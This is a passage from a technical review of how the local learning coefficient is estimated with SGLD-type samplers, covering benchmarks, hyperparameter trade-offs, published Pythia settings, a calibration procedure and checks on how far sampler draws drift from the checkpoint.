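Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed minima whose LLC they could calculate, which removed the uncertainty about the true value. They started from simple matrices of zeros and ones, then applied a random change of basis between the layers, which leaves the LLC unchanged but makes the weights look more like those of a real network. Most of the benchmark uses the most degenerate minima, where the LLC equals the global coefficient and Aoyagi's formula applies.

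| Size class | Layers | Width of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2 to 10 | 50 to 500 |
| 1M | 2 to 20 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 10M | 2 to 20 | 500 to 2,000 |
| 100M | 2 to 40 | 500 to 3,000 |

They ran each of the five samplers on 100 learning problems over a range of step sizes. Each run had a single chain of 50,000 steps, and only the last 5,000 counted. The main measure was the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, with its average and spread over networks. They also recorded how often a run ended in NaN ("not a number", the result of a numerical breakdown) and how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly by LLC.

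All five samplers could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but finding that step size required knowing the right answer. RMSProp SGLD and the Adam-like version stood out because they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and they also had a better combination of low error and low spread. With plain SGLD, a large share of runs broke down at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero.

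The two preconditioned samplers also ranked networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate LLC values. This is encouraging for developmental work, where the question is mostly whether the LLC went up or down. But the networks within a size class differ greatly in width and depth, and so in their true LLC. The LLCs of two neighbouring checkpoints of one language model may differ by only a few percent, which makes the checkpoints much harder to rank.

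Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like version because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's estimates jump to values orders of magnitude higher than d/2, the theoretical maximum, and its loss plot shows large spikes. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss plots. This makes RMSProp safer when the true value is unknown, since a wrong estimate from the Adam-like sampler can look plausible.

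The advantage of preconditioning was clearest at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000. It also depends on the kind of minimum. In a separate test on networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the special minima with generic ones, which are usually less degenerate. Plain SGLD was accurate at the generic minima but underestimated the LLC at the special ones. The preconditioned samplers consistently overestimated it at the generic minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. The momentum samplers did best across both kinds. Calculating the LLC at a generic minimum becomes infeasible for larger networks, so nobody knows whether the same ranking holds at 100 million parameters.

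RMSProp SGLD is currently the best-supported default sampler. The evidence for its stability across step sizes is stronger than the evidence for the accuracy of its values, because no one knows which kind of minimum a trained transformer resembles.

### The gap in the theory

An average over a chain equals the posterior average only under certain conditions, which Cai (2026) lists for a closely related estimator in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. The chain must mix (forget where it started), the number of draws must grow, and the step-size error must vanish. A fixed step size violates the last condition however long the chain runs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats ordinary stochastic gradient descent as a Langevin sampler and states an error of order √ε + 1/B, where B is the batch size, and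 running more steps reduces neither term.

Even these results need assumptions about the loss landscape. Many convergence theorems require that the gradient grow at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. The loss of an M-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the gradient grows much faster than the distance. They also cite earlier work showing that a Langevin sampler with a fixed step size can diverge when the gradient grows too fast.

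The smallest example is a network with two layers of one weight each that has to learn the output zero. Its loss is a²b². With nβ = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint, a chain at a = b = 5 jumps to −7.5, then to about 35, then to about −4,100, overshooting by more each time. This runaway behavior starts at about a = b = 4.5. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a chain that runs forever will eventually land in a region where this happens. But with γ = 1 the draws rarely stray much beyond a distance of 1 from the minimum, so a chain of ordinary length will almost certainly never reach one.

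This suggests why samplers can work near a checkpoint even though the theorems about the whole landscape fail, but it is not a proof. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that a theorem proving convergence inside a bounded region would not cover their own experiments, because the Gaussian pull makes distant draws less likely but not impossible. They regard the question of which region a chain effectively explores as a central open problem.

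Samplers used in practice are further from the theory than those in the benchmark. The 200-step chains of Hoogland and colleagues are typical, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also uses 200 draws. Ji and colleagues run 160 to 210 updates on Pythia-1B and average over all of them, including the early ones near the checkpoint, whereas the benchmark discarded the first 45,000 steps. A larger step size can make up for some of the difference, so the number of steps alone doesn't show that the short chains are too short. Still, the benchmark tested samplers that had a long time to settle. Cai describes a similar setup as a "fixed-step local probe" rather than an exact posterior sampler, and that description seems right for these runs too.

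### From deep linear networks to transformers

The deep linear results should be taken seriously because the networks have up to 100 million parameters and are highly degenerate, so SGLD could easily have failed on them. A sampler that couldn't handle this easier case would be hard to trust on a transformer.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran a small test on a real language model, a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. They measured individual heads at several checkpoints with four different step sizes. RMSProp SGLD gave more consistent curves of LLC against training time across step sizes than plain SGLD did, and its loss plots had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, RMSProp SGLD returned NaN, while plain SGLD could return a believable curve that was probably wrong, without warning. Since the true LLC is unknown, this test measures consistency and can't detect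 an error shared by all the runs.

Several differences limit how far these results apply to language models. In the main tests, a network of the same form generated the data and the chain started at an exact minimum, and neither is true of a language model. Deep linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy that other models can have, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note. Their learning coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that leave the set of minima, whereas in other models it can be lower, for example where the loss rises as the fourth power.

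*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates the exact learning coefficient for a class of two-parameter models. The paper applies it to networks that raise each activation to a fixed power and use the same weights in every layer. Deeper networks of this kind have extremely flat minima. With squared activations, the coefficient falls from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five.

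SGLD gave too low a value in every case that ran. For squared activations, the error grew from 9.7 percent with one layer to 75.2 percent with five, and some of the deepest networks with higher powers produced NaN. These models have only two parameters, so model size can't be the cause.

The settings probably explain part of the failure. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran every chain for 10,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. Over that many steps, the noise alone typically moves a parameter by about 0.3, while the pull toward the checkpoint would let it spread to about 1. When the minimum is this flat, the chain stops before it has reached most of the region where the loss starts to rise. A longer chain might do much better. But someone studying a transformer has no exact value to check the estimate against, so they could not tell that the chain was too short. At a very flat minimum, the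 estimate would be steady and plausible but much too low.

For now, comparisons between LLC estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. Lau and colleagues say this about their measurements on ResNet18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown, and they compare only models that differ in one factor, such as the learning rate. The same reasoning supports comparing checkpoints of one model with identical sampler settings, provided the sampler's error stays about the same between checkpoints. The tests on polynomial networks show how this assumption can fail. If a model moves into a flatter region during training, the error can grow as the true LLC falls, which exaggerates the drop.

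Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose freezing all but two weights of a larger model and calculating the coefficient of the remaining two-dimensional slice. This would provide more exact values for checking a sampler's estimates. Their algorithm needs a loss that behaves like a polynomial near the minimum and a way to construct that polynomial, but they don't solve how to construct it for general neural networks.

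## Choosing step size, temperature, localization and chain length

With any sampler, four settings largely determine the estimate. The inverse temperature nβ and the localization strength γ define the localized posterior, and therefore what the estimate measures. The step size ε and the number of steps determine how closely the draws follow that distribution. It makes sense to fix nβ and γ first, because a step size that works at one temperature usually fails at another.

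### What the estimate counts in a quadratic valley

Suppose that in some direction the loss rises as ½μu², where u is the distance from the checkpoint and μ is the curvature, an eigenvalue of the Hessian. Along this direction the localized posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average excess loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up all the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

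Ji and colleagues derive this formula for a chain that has settled around an exact minimum. As nβ goes to infinity with γ fixed, every curved direction contributes one half, as it does in the true λ. At any finite nβ, a direction whose curvature equals γ/nβ makes half of its full contribution, so γ/nβ acts as a soft threshold.

On Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which puts the threshold at a curvature of 10:

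| Curvature μ | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the true λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.5 |

An estimate can therefore stay small in a model with billions of parameters. Ten million directions with a curvature of 0.001 give an estimate of 500, although their true λ is 5 million. An estimate of 500 could also come from 1,100 directions with a curvature of 100, whose true λ is 550, so the estimate alone can't distinguish the two models.

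When nearly all directions lie below the threshold, the estimate is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, and it hardly depends on how many directions the data constrain. A change in training that only makes existing directions steeper will therefore raise the estimate, even though λ stays the same. For example, a direction whose curvature grows from 1 to 10 contributes five and a half times as much.

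### Inverse temperature

If nβ is too low, the chain draws weights with much higher loss than the checkpoint. The average excess loss is λ̂/nβ, so an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the average draw is 3.3 nats per token worse than the checkpoint. Such a draw typically gives the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability the checkpoint gave it. The loss trace, which plots the loss of each draw against the sampling step, rises steeply in this case and may level off near the loss of random guessing, so a level trace doesn't prove that the temperature is right.

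A high nβ keeps the draws near the bottom of the loss basin but makes sampling harder. The estimate is nβ times a small difference between two noisy averages, so an error of 0.01 nats in the baseline loss L_n(w*) shifts it by 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by 30 at nβ = 3,000. The gradient term also grows with nβ, so the loss trace spikes unless the step size shrinks to match. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, a strong gradient term can pull the loss below the baseline and make the estimate negative, as happened to Ji and colleagues on Pythia-1B at nβ = 636.

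Watanabe's theorem seems to settle the choice, since it takes β proportional to 1/log n. Urdshals and colleagues call 1/log n the only principled setting, but found it too small for stable estimation on Pythia. Whether it is small depends on what n counts:

| What n counts | n | nβ if β = 1/log n |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in one batch of the Pythia measurement | 32 | 9.2 |
| Scored tokens in the test by Ji and colleagues | 5,475 | 636 |
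| Sequences in Pythia's training run | 146 million | 7.8 million |
| Tokens in Pythia's training run | 300 billion | 11 billion |

The complaint makes sense if n is the number of sequences in a batch, because 9.2 is below the 30 that Urdshals and colleagues chose. If n is the size of the training set, the theoretical value is hundreds of thousands of times too large for their settings. The rule would give their nβ of 30 for a dataset of only about 150 examples.

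The theorem also allows more choices of β than the rule does. As Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, β can be β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀, and the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only as n goes to infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which temperature to use for a fixed dataset.

The strength of a given nβ also depends on how the loss is averaged. An nβ of 30 is 2,048 times as strong when applied to the total loss of a 2,048-token sequence as when applied to the average loss per token. Ji and colleagues scored only closing brackets in their SGLD runs but divided by all positions. Brackets filled about a third of the positions, so the effective nβ was about a third of the stated one.

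In theory the choice of temperature shouldn't matter much, because a colder posterior has a lower average loss and the factor nβ makes up for it. In practice the estimate changes, because raising nβ lowers the threshold γ/nβ in the quadratic formula, so more directions count. If the curvatures fell into two well-separated groups, some steep and the rest nearly flat, the estimate would stay constant over a range of temperatures, and that range would be the natural place to measure.

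Ji and colleagues looked for a plateau by computing the curvature spectrum of all 144 components of Pythia-1B on their bracket-matching task and evaluating the formula over a wide range of nβ/γ. They found none. The estimate grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the ratio between 10,000 and 1 million, and faster still from 1 million to 100 million, as more of the weakly curved directions began to count. This suggests that a large language model may have no natural temperature, though the evidence comes from one model and one narrow task.

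Chen and Murfet (2025) interpret this more positively in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the distribution of sequences down into modes, which are patterns ordered by strength. In text, a strong mode might be that a capital letter follows a full stop, and a weak one might concern the spelling of a rare name. They show theoretically that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimate then describes the geometry for a simplified data distribution without the weak modes, and the inverse temperature works as a "resolution dial".

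On this view, an estimate at a low nβ can validly measure coarse structure. But a researcher who wants to watch a rare skill develop may need a finer resolution, and no one yet knows which nβ corresponds to which patterns in a real model. Urdshals and colleagues accept that nβ sets the resolution, but still list the effect of temperature among the things the field doesn't fully understand.

### Localization

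In a flat direction, only the pull toward the checkpoint limits the draws, which settle at a typical distance of 1/√γ for each parameter. That distance is about 0.06 for γ = 300 and 0.1 for γ = 100. If γ is too low, the draws wander along flat directions until the valley bends or they reach a different solution. The trace then typically keeps drifting upward, or jumps to a new level and stays there.

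If γ is too high, the chain mostly samples the Gaussian localization term, yet the trace looks ideal because it levels off almost at once, just above the baseline. A simple test is to double γ. If the estimate falls by half, most of the directions that contribute to it lie below the threshold, and the estimate is essentially a sum of curvatures.

Setting γ also involves choosing a unit of distance. A single γ for all parameters lets a small weight move as far as a large one, so small weights change more in relative terms. Ji and colleagues therefore scaled each weight matrix by its typical size in their main measurements. At the final checkpoint, the resulting ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from zero-ablation. When they repeated the measurement with the same absolute spread for every weight, the correlation rose to 0.86. The overall size of the perturbations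 also changed, so the units may not explain the whole difference, but the ranking does depend on how the pull is set up.

Raising nβ and γ by the same factor limits the damage to the model without changing the threshold, because the quadratic formula depends only on the ratio nβ/γ. Multiplying both by 100, for example, leaves the estimate unchanged but lowers the average excess loss a hundredfold, because the draws stay ten times closer to the checkpoint. If the step size is also divided by 100, the chain needs no more steps than before. But the variance of the minibatch noise becomes 100 times as large relative to that of the sampler's own noise, so the batches may have to grow. In a real network the estimate will also change somewhat, because the loss isn't exactly quadratic.

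### Step size

For plain SGLD in a quadratic valley, the chain diverges once ε exceeds 4/(nβμ + γ) for the steepest direction. Errors begin well before that. A settled chain overstates the contribution of a direction by the factor

1 / (1 − ε(nβμ + γ)/4)

When the step size is a quarter of the limit, the steepest direction contributes a third more than it should. At half the limit it contributes twice as much as it should, and the trace still looks stable. This may partly explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland got plausible but probably wrong curves from plain SGLD on a small transformer.

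When ε is too small, the draws stay close to the checkpoint and the trace is a gentle upward slope. The early part of a chain follows a simple rule. Before either the loss gradient or the pull has had time to act, the variance of each parameter grows by ε per step, so the average over S steps gives an estimate of about

nβ × ε × S × (sum of the curvatures) / 4

This expression contains neither γ nor the number of constrained directions. Researchers can use it to check whether the chain has settled. If doubling the step size or the number of steps doubles the estimate, the chain hasn't settled, and the estimate mainly reflects how long the chain ran.

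A finer resolution also takes more steps. The steepest direction limits the step size, while the flattest directions need about 3/(εγ) steps to reach 95 percent of their final variance. If the highest curvature is 1,000 and the step size is a quarter of the stability limit, the flattest directions need about 300 steps at nβ/γ = 0.1 and about 30,000 at nβ/γ = 10. Preconditioning reduces this difference but doesn't remove the trade-off, which makes low values of nβ/γ attractive for large models.

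Larger models also need smaller steps. Urdshals and colleagues lowered ε from 10⁻³ for Pythia-14M to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Pythia-6.9B, a factor of about 330, while the parameter count grew by a factor of about 490. The product of step size and parameter count stays between roughly 9,000 and 42,000 for all nine models. Before preconditioning, this product is the squared length of the random part of a step, so each step moves the whole model a similar total distance at every size but moves each individual weight much less in the large models.

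### Chain length, burn-in and the number of chains

The number of steps a chain needs depends on ε and γ. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ran 200 steps of SGLD on a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, using ε = 10⁻³ and γ = 200. By the rule above, the flattest directions settle within about 15 steps. Wang and colleagues kept every draw, with no burn-in, which in the quadratic case lowers a flat direction's contribution by less than 3 percent.

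By contrast, the runs that Ji and colleagues made on Pythia-1B with the standard settings of a common software library were too short by the same formula. They took 160 steps with γ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, and the flattest directions would have needed about 3,000. When such a chain stops, the average contribution of a weakly curved direction has reached only about 7.5 percent of its settled value. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ would help, but at that step size the chains for MLP blocks and for the full model diverged.

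Urdshals and colleagues ran the preconditioned chains on Pythia-6.9B for 100 steps, whereas 3/(εγ) is about 3,300 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because preconditioning can make the actual steps much larger when gradients are small. But they would have to be about thirty times larger for the flattest directions to settle within the run.

The choice of which draws to average affects estimates from short chains. When Ji and colleagues recalculated the estimates from their main SGLD sweep using only the last 60 draws instead of all updates, they rose by a median factor of 1.89. Even within those 60 draws, the loss was higher in the second half than in the first for 90.5 percent of the single-component runs, so it was still rising in most chains when they stopped. The ranking of components barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the old and new estimates.

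Several chains are better than one because the differences between them indicate the size of the sampling error. Ji and colleagues set a stricter standard for a separate measurement, which used a Metropolis sampler on full batches. They ran four chains and required an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 400, and they doubled the number of draws for runs that failed. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it approaches 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision.

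The standard settings for large models can hardly meet this requirement, because four chains of 100 steps produce only 400 draws, and neighbouring draws are strongly correlated. R-hat can also be misleading, because chains that all start at w* agree at first only because none has moved far. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in the Metropolis measurement by starting each chain at a different random point near the checkpoint.

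### Published settings

The table below lists settings for small transformers and for Pythia. The threshold column gives γ/nβ, the curvature at which a direction would contribute half its full value once the chain has settled.

| Source | What they sampled | nβ | γ | Threshold γ/nβ | Step size | Chains × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, 3M | 30 | 200 | 6.7 | 10⁻³ | 4 × 200 |
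| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 30 | 300 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 4 × 200 |
| | Pythia-31M, 70M | 30 | 300 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 200 |
| | Pythia-160M, 410M | 30 | 300 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 200 |
| | Pythia-1B, 1.4B | 30 | 300 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 30 | 300 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 |
| | Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 300 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 100 |
| Ji and colleagues, main SGLD sweep | Pythia-1B, one head | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 160 |
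| | Pythia-1B, one MLP block | 1.77 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 160 |
| | Pythia-1B, one layer | 1.77 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 180 |
| | Pythia-1B, full model | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 210 |
| Ji and colleagues, library settings | Pythia-1B, parts and full model | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 0.16 or 0.06 | 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 160 |

Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD with batches of 32 sequences, and the other runs used plain SGLD. In the main sweep by Ji and colleagues, the threshold has little meaning because the localization pull has almost no effect in 160 steps. With a γ of 0.012 and a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the pull would need about 10 million steps to take full effect.

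Urdshals and colleagues report very small estimates for the Pythia models, on the order of hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They list these unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice. The high threshold is one reason the estimates are so small, since directions with curvature well below 10 contribute almost nothing.

The other reason is that nβ = 30 effectively caps the estimate. At this temperature, an estimate of 300 requires an average excess loss of 10 nats per token, which is already close to the total loss of uniform guessing. Almost any language model will therefore get an estimate of a few hundred at most, whatever its size. An estimate in the hundreds also means that the draws predict text much worse than the checkpoint does and lie too far from it for the quadratic formula to be reliable.

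### Which estimates can be compared

These numbers show that a published estimate can't be taken as the true LLC, or divided by the parameter count to measure how much of its capacity a model uses. Estimates from different papers are comparable only if the temperature, localization, step size, number of steps, averaging and loss all match.

The estimates from Urdshals and colleagues are hard to compare across model sizes. Although nβ and γ were the same for every Pythia model, the step size fell by a factor of 330 and the number of steps halved at 1 billion parameters. If Pythia-6.9B has a lower estimate than expected compared with Pythia-410M, the cause may be that each weight travelled a shorter distance. Comparisons between heads and MLP blocks have a similar problem in the main sweep by Ji and colleagues, who gave the two kinds of component different settings.

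The best-supported comparisons are between checkpoints of one model, or between components of the same kind, with every setting fixed. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only across the training of a single model, hypothesizing that temperature doesn't distort these comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't vouch for the absolute values of estimates in transformers, but they expect the estimates to rank two attention heads correctly.

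Some direct evidence suggests that rankings are robust. In the Metropolis measurement, Ji and colleagues halved and doubled the temperature and the allowed spread for 18 components of Pythia-1B, and the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.975 or better. The estimates themselves changed almost exactly in proportion to nβ/γ, so their absolute size depended largely on the settings.

A larger change of temperature can reverse a ranking, however. Imagine that checkpoint A has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 100, and checkpoint B has 10,000 directions with a curvature of 0.1:

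| | nβ/γ = 0.1 | nβ/γ = 10 | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 455 | 500 | 500 |
| Checkpoint B | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

With the Pythia settings, the curve would fall steeply from A to B, although the true λ rises tenfold. Fixed settings apply the same distortion rule to both checkpoints, but that rule may not preserve the order of their λ values. The order is most likely to be wrong for a model whose curvatures change a lot during training.

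Even the dates of stages can depend on the temperature. When Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of the small transformer on several new datasets, a decline in the LLC that had run from step 6,500 to 8,500 instead ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 on some datasets and flattened out on others. They thought the increase of nβ from 23 to 30 was a more likely cause than the data, but they didn't isolate the cause. Still, a boundary that moves by 1,000 steps after such a small adjustment is imprecise. A stage that shows up at only one temperature needs strong independent evidence.

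### A calibration procedure

The following procedure combines the consequences of the quadratic formula with checks that these studies used separately. It is a suggestion rather than an established protocol, and the limits of 0.1 nats and 10 percent are judgement calls.

1. Fix the data, the averaging of the loss and the set of parameters to sample. Choose at least three calibration checkpoints, from early, middle and late training, because settings that work late may fail early. Ji and colleagues used six for their main measurements and left them out of the final statistics. For the SGLD sweep they tuned on a single checkpoint, at step 2,000.

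2. Run a short pilot at nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and divide the estimate by nβ to get the average excess loss. If it exceeds 0.1 nats, multiply nβ and γ by the same factor and divide the step size by it. Stop when the excess is below the limit at every calibration checkpoint. Starting from an excess of 3.3 nats, this takes a factor of about 33, which gives an nβ of about 1,000 and a γ of about 10,000.

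3. Start with a step size at which the trace barely moves and raise it by factors of about three until spikes or NaN appear. Then go back down until two neighbouring step sizes give estimates within 10 percent of each other, and keep the smaller one. If no such pair exists, try larger batches, a preconditioned sampler or a lower nβ/γ.

4. Double the number of steps until the average loss in the second half of the retained draws exceeds that in the first half by no more than the typical difference between chains. Discard the initial rise as burn-in. Then go back to the previous step and check that the two step sizes still agree, since short chains can hide a problem.

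5. Run four chains from different starting points near the checkpoint, and continue until R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is at least 400. If one chain disagrees with the rest, look at its trace before averaging, because it may have left the valley.

6. Freeze the settings and measure every checkpoint with them. Repeat a sample of checkpoints with nβ halved and doubled at fixed γ, and include the points on both sides of each supposed stage boundary. Treat a rise, a fall or a boundary as a finding only if it appears at all three temperatures.

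7. Set a compute limit in advance. If it runs out before the chains settle, report the result as the response to a sampling run of that length, as Ji and colleagues do for their SGLD sweep, and give the step size and number of steps with it. Calling such a number an LLC would be misleading.

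## Checking how far the draws move the model

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the surroundings of one checkpoint, but a chain can converge and still sample models too different from it. R-hat, effective sample size and a flat loss trace show only whether the draws come reliably from some distribution. If the sampled models no longer predict text the way the checkpoint does, their losses are little evidence of what the checkpoint has learned.

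*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) follows a careful version of the usual practice on small networks that suddenly start to generalize late in training. It tries 25 combinations of step size and γ, requires an R-hat of at most 1.10 both before and after the network starts to generalize, and keeps the combination whose estimates vary least. For one task, this led to ε = 10⁻³ and γ = 300. With those settings, each weight spreads by about 0.06 in flat directions within about ten steps, whatever the random seed. Agreement between the chains therefore doesn't show whether 0.06 is a small or large change to the weights.

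### The bracket study and its acceptance region

Ji and colleagues checked this directly on Pythia-1B. They wanted to know whether LLC-style measurements identify the components that perform a computation, so they chose a task simple enough to trace by other means. The text consists of nested brackets of up to four types, and the model has to predict the closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. At the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct at 59.5 percent of the scored positions. About three quarters of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at those positions.

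They identified 26 of the 144 components as the circuit for this task by removing and replacing component outputs. They then measured all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, using 128 strings of 128 tokens with 5,475 scored positions in total.

They also defined an acceptance region around each checkpoint. A draw is inside the region if it meets four conditions:

- The KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
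- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, up or down.
- The accuracy changes by at most 0.02.
- No weight tensor moves by more than half its typical size, meaning the root-mean-square of its entries.

The first three conditions must hold at the scored positions and across the whole strings. They must also hold a quarter of the way and halfway from the checkpoint to the draw. For scale, changing a model's probabilities for two possible tokens from 60/40 to 50/50 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

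These limits are judgement calls, although Ji and colleagues fixed them before comparing checkpoints. The region also constrains behaviour only on bracket strings, so a draw inside it could have lost some unrelated ability. The limit on movement is the easiest to dispute. A singular model has flat directions along which the weights can move far without changing the output, so a draw that fails only this limit might still be good. Failing the KL condition is more serious, because the draw is then a different model for the purposes of the task.

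### Where the chains went

For the displacement experiment, Ji and colleagues ran plain SGLD on four attention heads, one MLP block and the full model, at training steps 0, 2,000, 32,000 and 143,000. They ran two chains in each of these 24 conditions. They tested the standard settings of a common software library (γ = 100, with two values each of nβ and ε), the settings of their own main sweep, and a version with an extremely strong pull toward the checkpoint. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which shows the full model at the final checkpoint. Its loss before sampling was 1.38 nats.

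| Settings | Movement ÷ typical weight | Chains ending inside | KL from checkpoint | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Standard, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Standard, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Standard, nβ = 1,700, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| Main sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
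| Strong pull, γ = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

Except in the strong-pull runs, every chain ended outside the region, with a typical KL divergence 78 to 177 times the KL threshold. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold or on the limit on movement, which is disputable.

The standard settings also gave negative estimates in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, the medians were −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700, so the average loss along the chain was about 0.3 nats below the checkpoint's. Ji and colleagues explain that the gradient term fine-tuned the model on the sampling data. Since only closing brackets counted toward the loss, a model can probably lower it by predicting closing brackets everywhere. In the first row of the table, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81. Someone who watched only the loss trace might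 think the chain was staying close to a good solution.

### Noise sets the distance

Simple arithmetic predicts most of this movement. The noise adds ε to the variance of every weight at each step, so after S steps it alone has moved each weight by about

√(ε × S)

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 160 steps, noise alone typically moves a weight by 0.04. That is more than the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, which is about 0.024, judging by the study's figures. Across all 144 components and 154 checkpoints, the noise in the main sweep would move the weights by a median of 2.59 times their typical size.

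The pull toward the checkpoint slows the spread and eventually stops it. With this pull, the variance after S steps is approximately (1 − e^(−εγS))/γ. For the standard settings, raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ should therefore increase the movement by a factor of 2.32, which matches the measured ratio of 6.88/2.96. The formula doesn't include the inverse temperature, consistent with the table, where the movement is the same at both values of nβ.

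Although noise determines how far the model moves, the gradient still fine-tunes it and can change the loss a lot. With the standard settings, the gradient term in a single step was typically only a few thousandths as long as the noise term. But the noise spreads over millions of directions, most of which hardly affect the loss, while the gradient points in a single direction that does. An attention head has about 2.1 million parameters, so the noise along any one direction is about 1/1,450 of its total length. A gradient term 0.0014 times as long as the noise is therefore about twice as large as the noise along the gradient's direction.

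The gradient had less influence in the main sweep, which used a very low nβ. Ji and colleagues repeated these runs with the same random noise but no gradient term. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average loss was 10.56 nats with the gradient and 11.59 without it. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary gives 10.83, so the sampled models had kept almost none of their ability to do the task.

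### What a distant chain measures

When the draws are this bad, the full-model estimate can become an upside-down loss curve. If every draw has a loss of about 9.8 nats, whatever checkpoint the chain started from, the estimate is nβ × (9.8 − the checkpoint's loss), so it rises whenever the checkpoint's loss falls. In the main sweep, the estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss across the 154 checkpoints. A plateau in the estimate may therefore mean only that the loss was level.

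This explanation works less well later in training. From step 2,000 onward, a constant loss for the draws accounts for 49 percent of the variance on the four-bracket task and 18 percent on a simpler version with two bracket types.

The estimates for single components were more informative. Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's activations, and the component estimates rose with the probe's accuracy. The median correlation was 0.61 after they controlled for training time and the checkpoint's loss. It fell to 0.46 when they also controlled for weight size, which makes sense because noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more. Between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was only about 0.05. The distant chains followed a slow trend but were almost useless for dating a change, a main purpose of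 developmental measurements.

### Why a stronger pull is not enough

The obvious remedy is to raise γ. In flat directions, a settled chain spreads each weight by 1/√γ, which gives the γ needed for any amount of movement. The table combines this calculation, for a typical weight of 0.024, with a separate test in which Ji and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 33 components at every checkpoint. They made 256 draws for each component and checkpoint, and the last column shows how often all 256 were inside the region.

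| Movement ÷ typical weight | γ needed | All draws inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2.8 million | 99.96% |
| 0.05 | 690,000 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 170,000 | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 43,000 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 11,000 | 18% |

Ji and colleagues' target of 0.05 requires a γ of about 7 × 10⁵. The target is somewhat strict for single components, but even the smallest γ in the table is about 100 times the standard setting.

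With γ = 7 × 10⁵ and nβ = 636, the threshold γ/nβ is a curvature of about 1,100, so the draws follow the Gaussian around the checkpoint. The estimate is then a sum of curvatures, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights gives the same number without running a chain.

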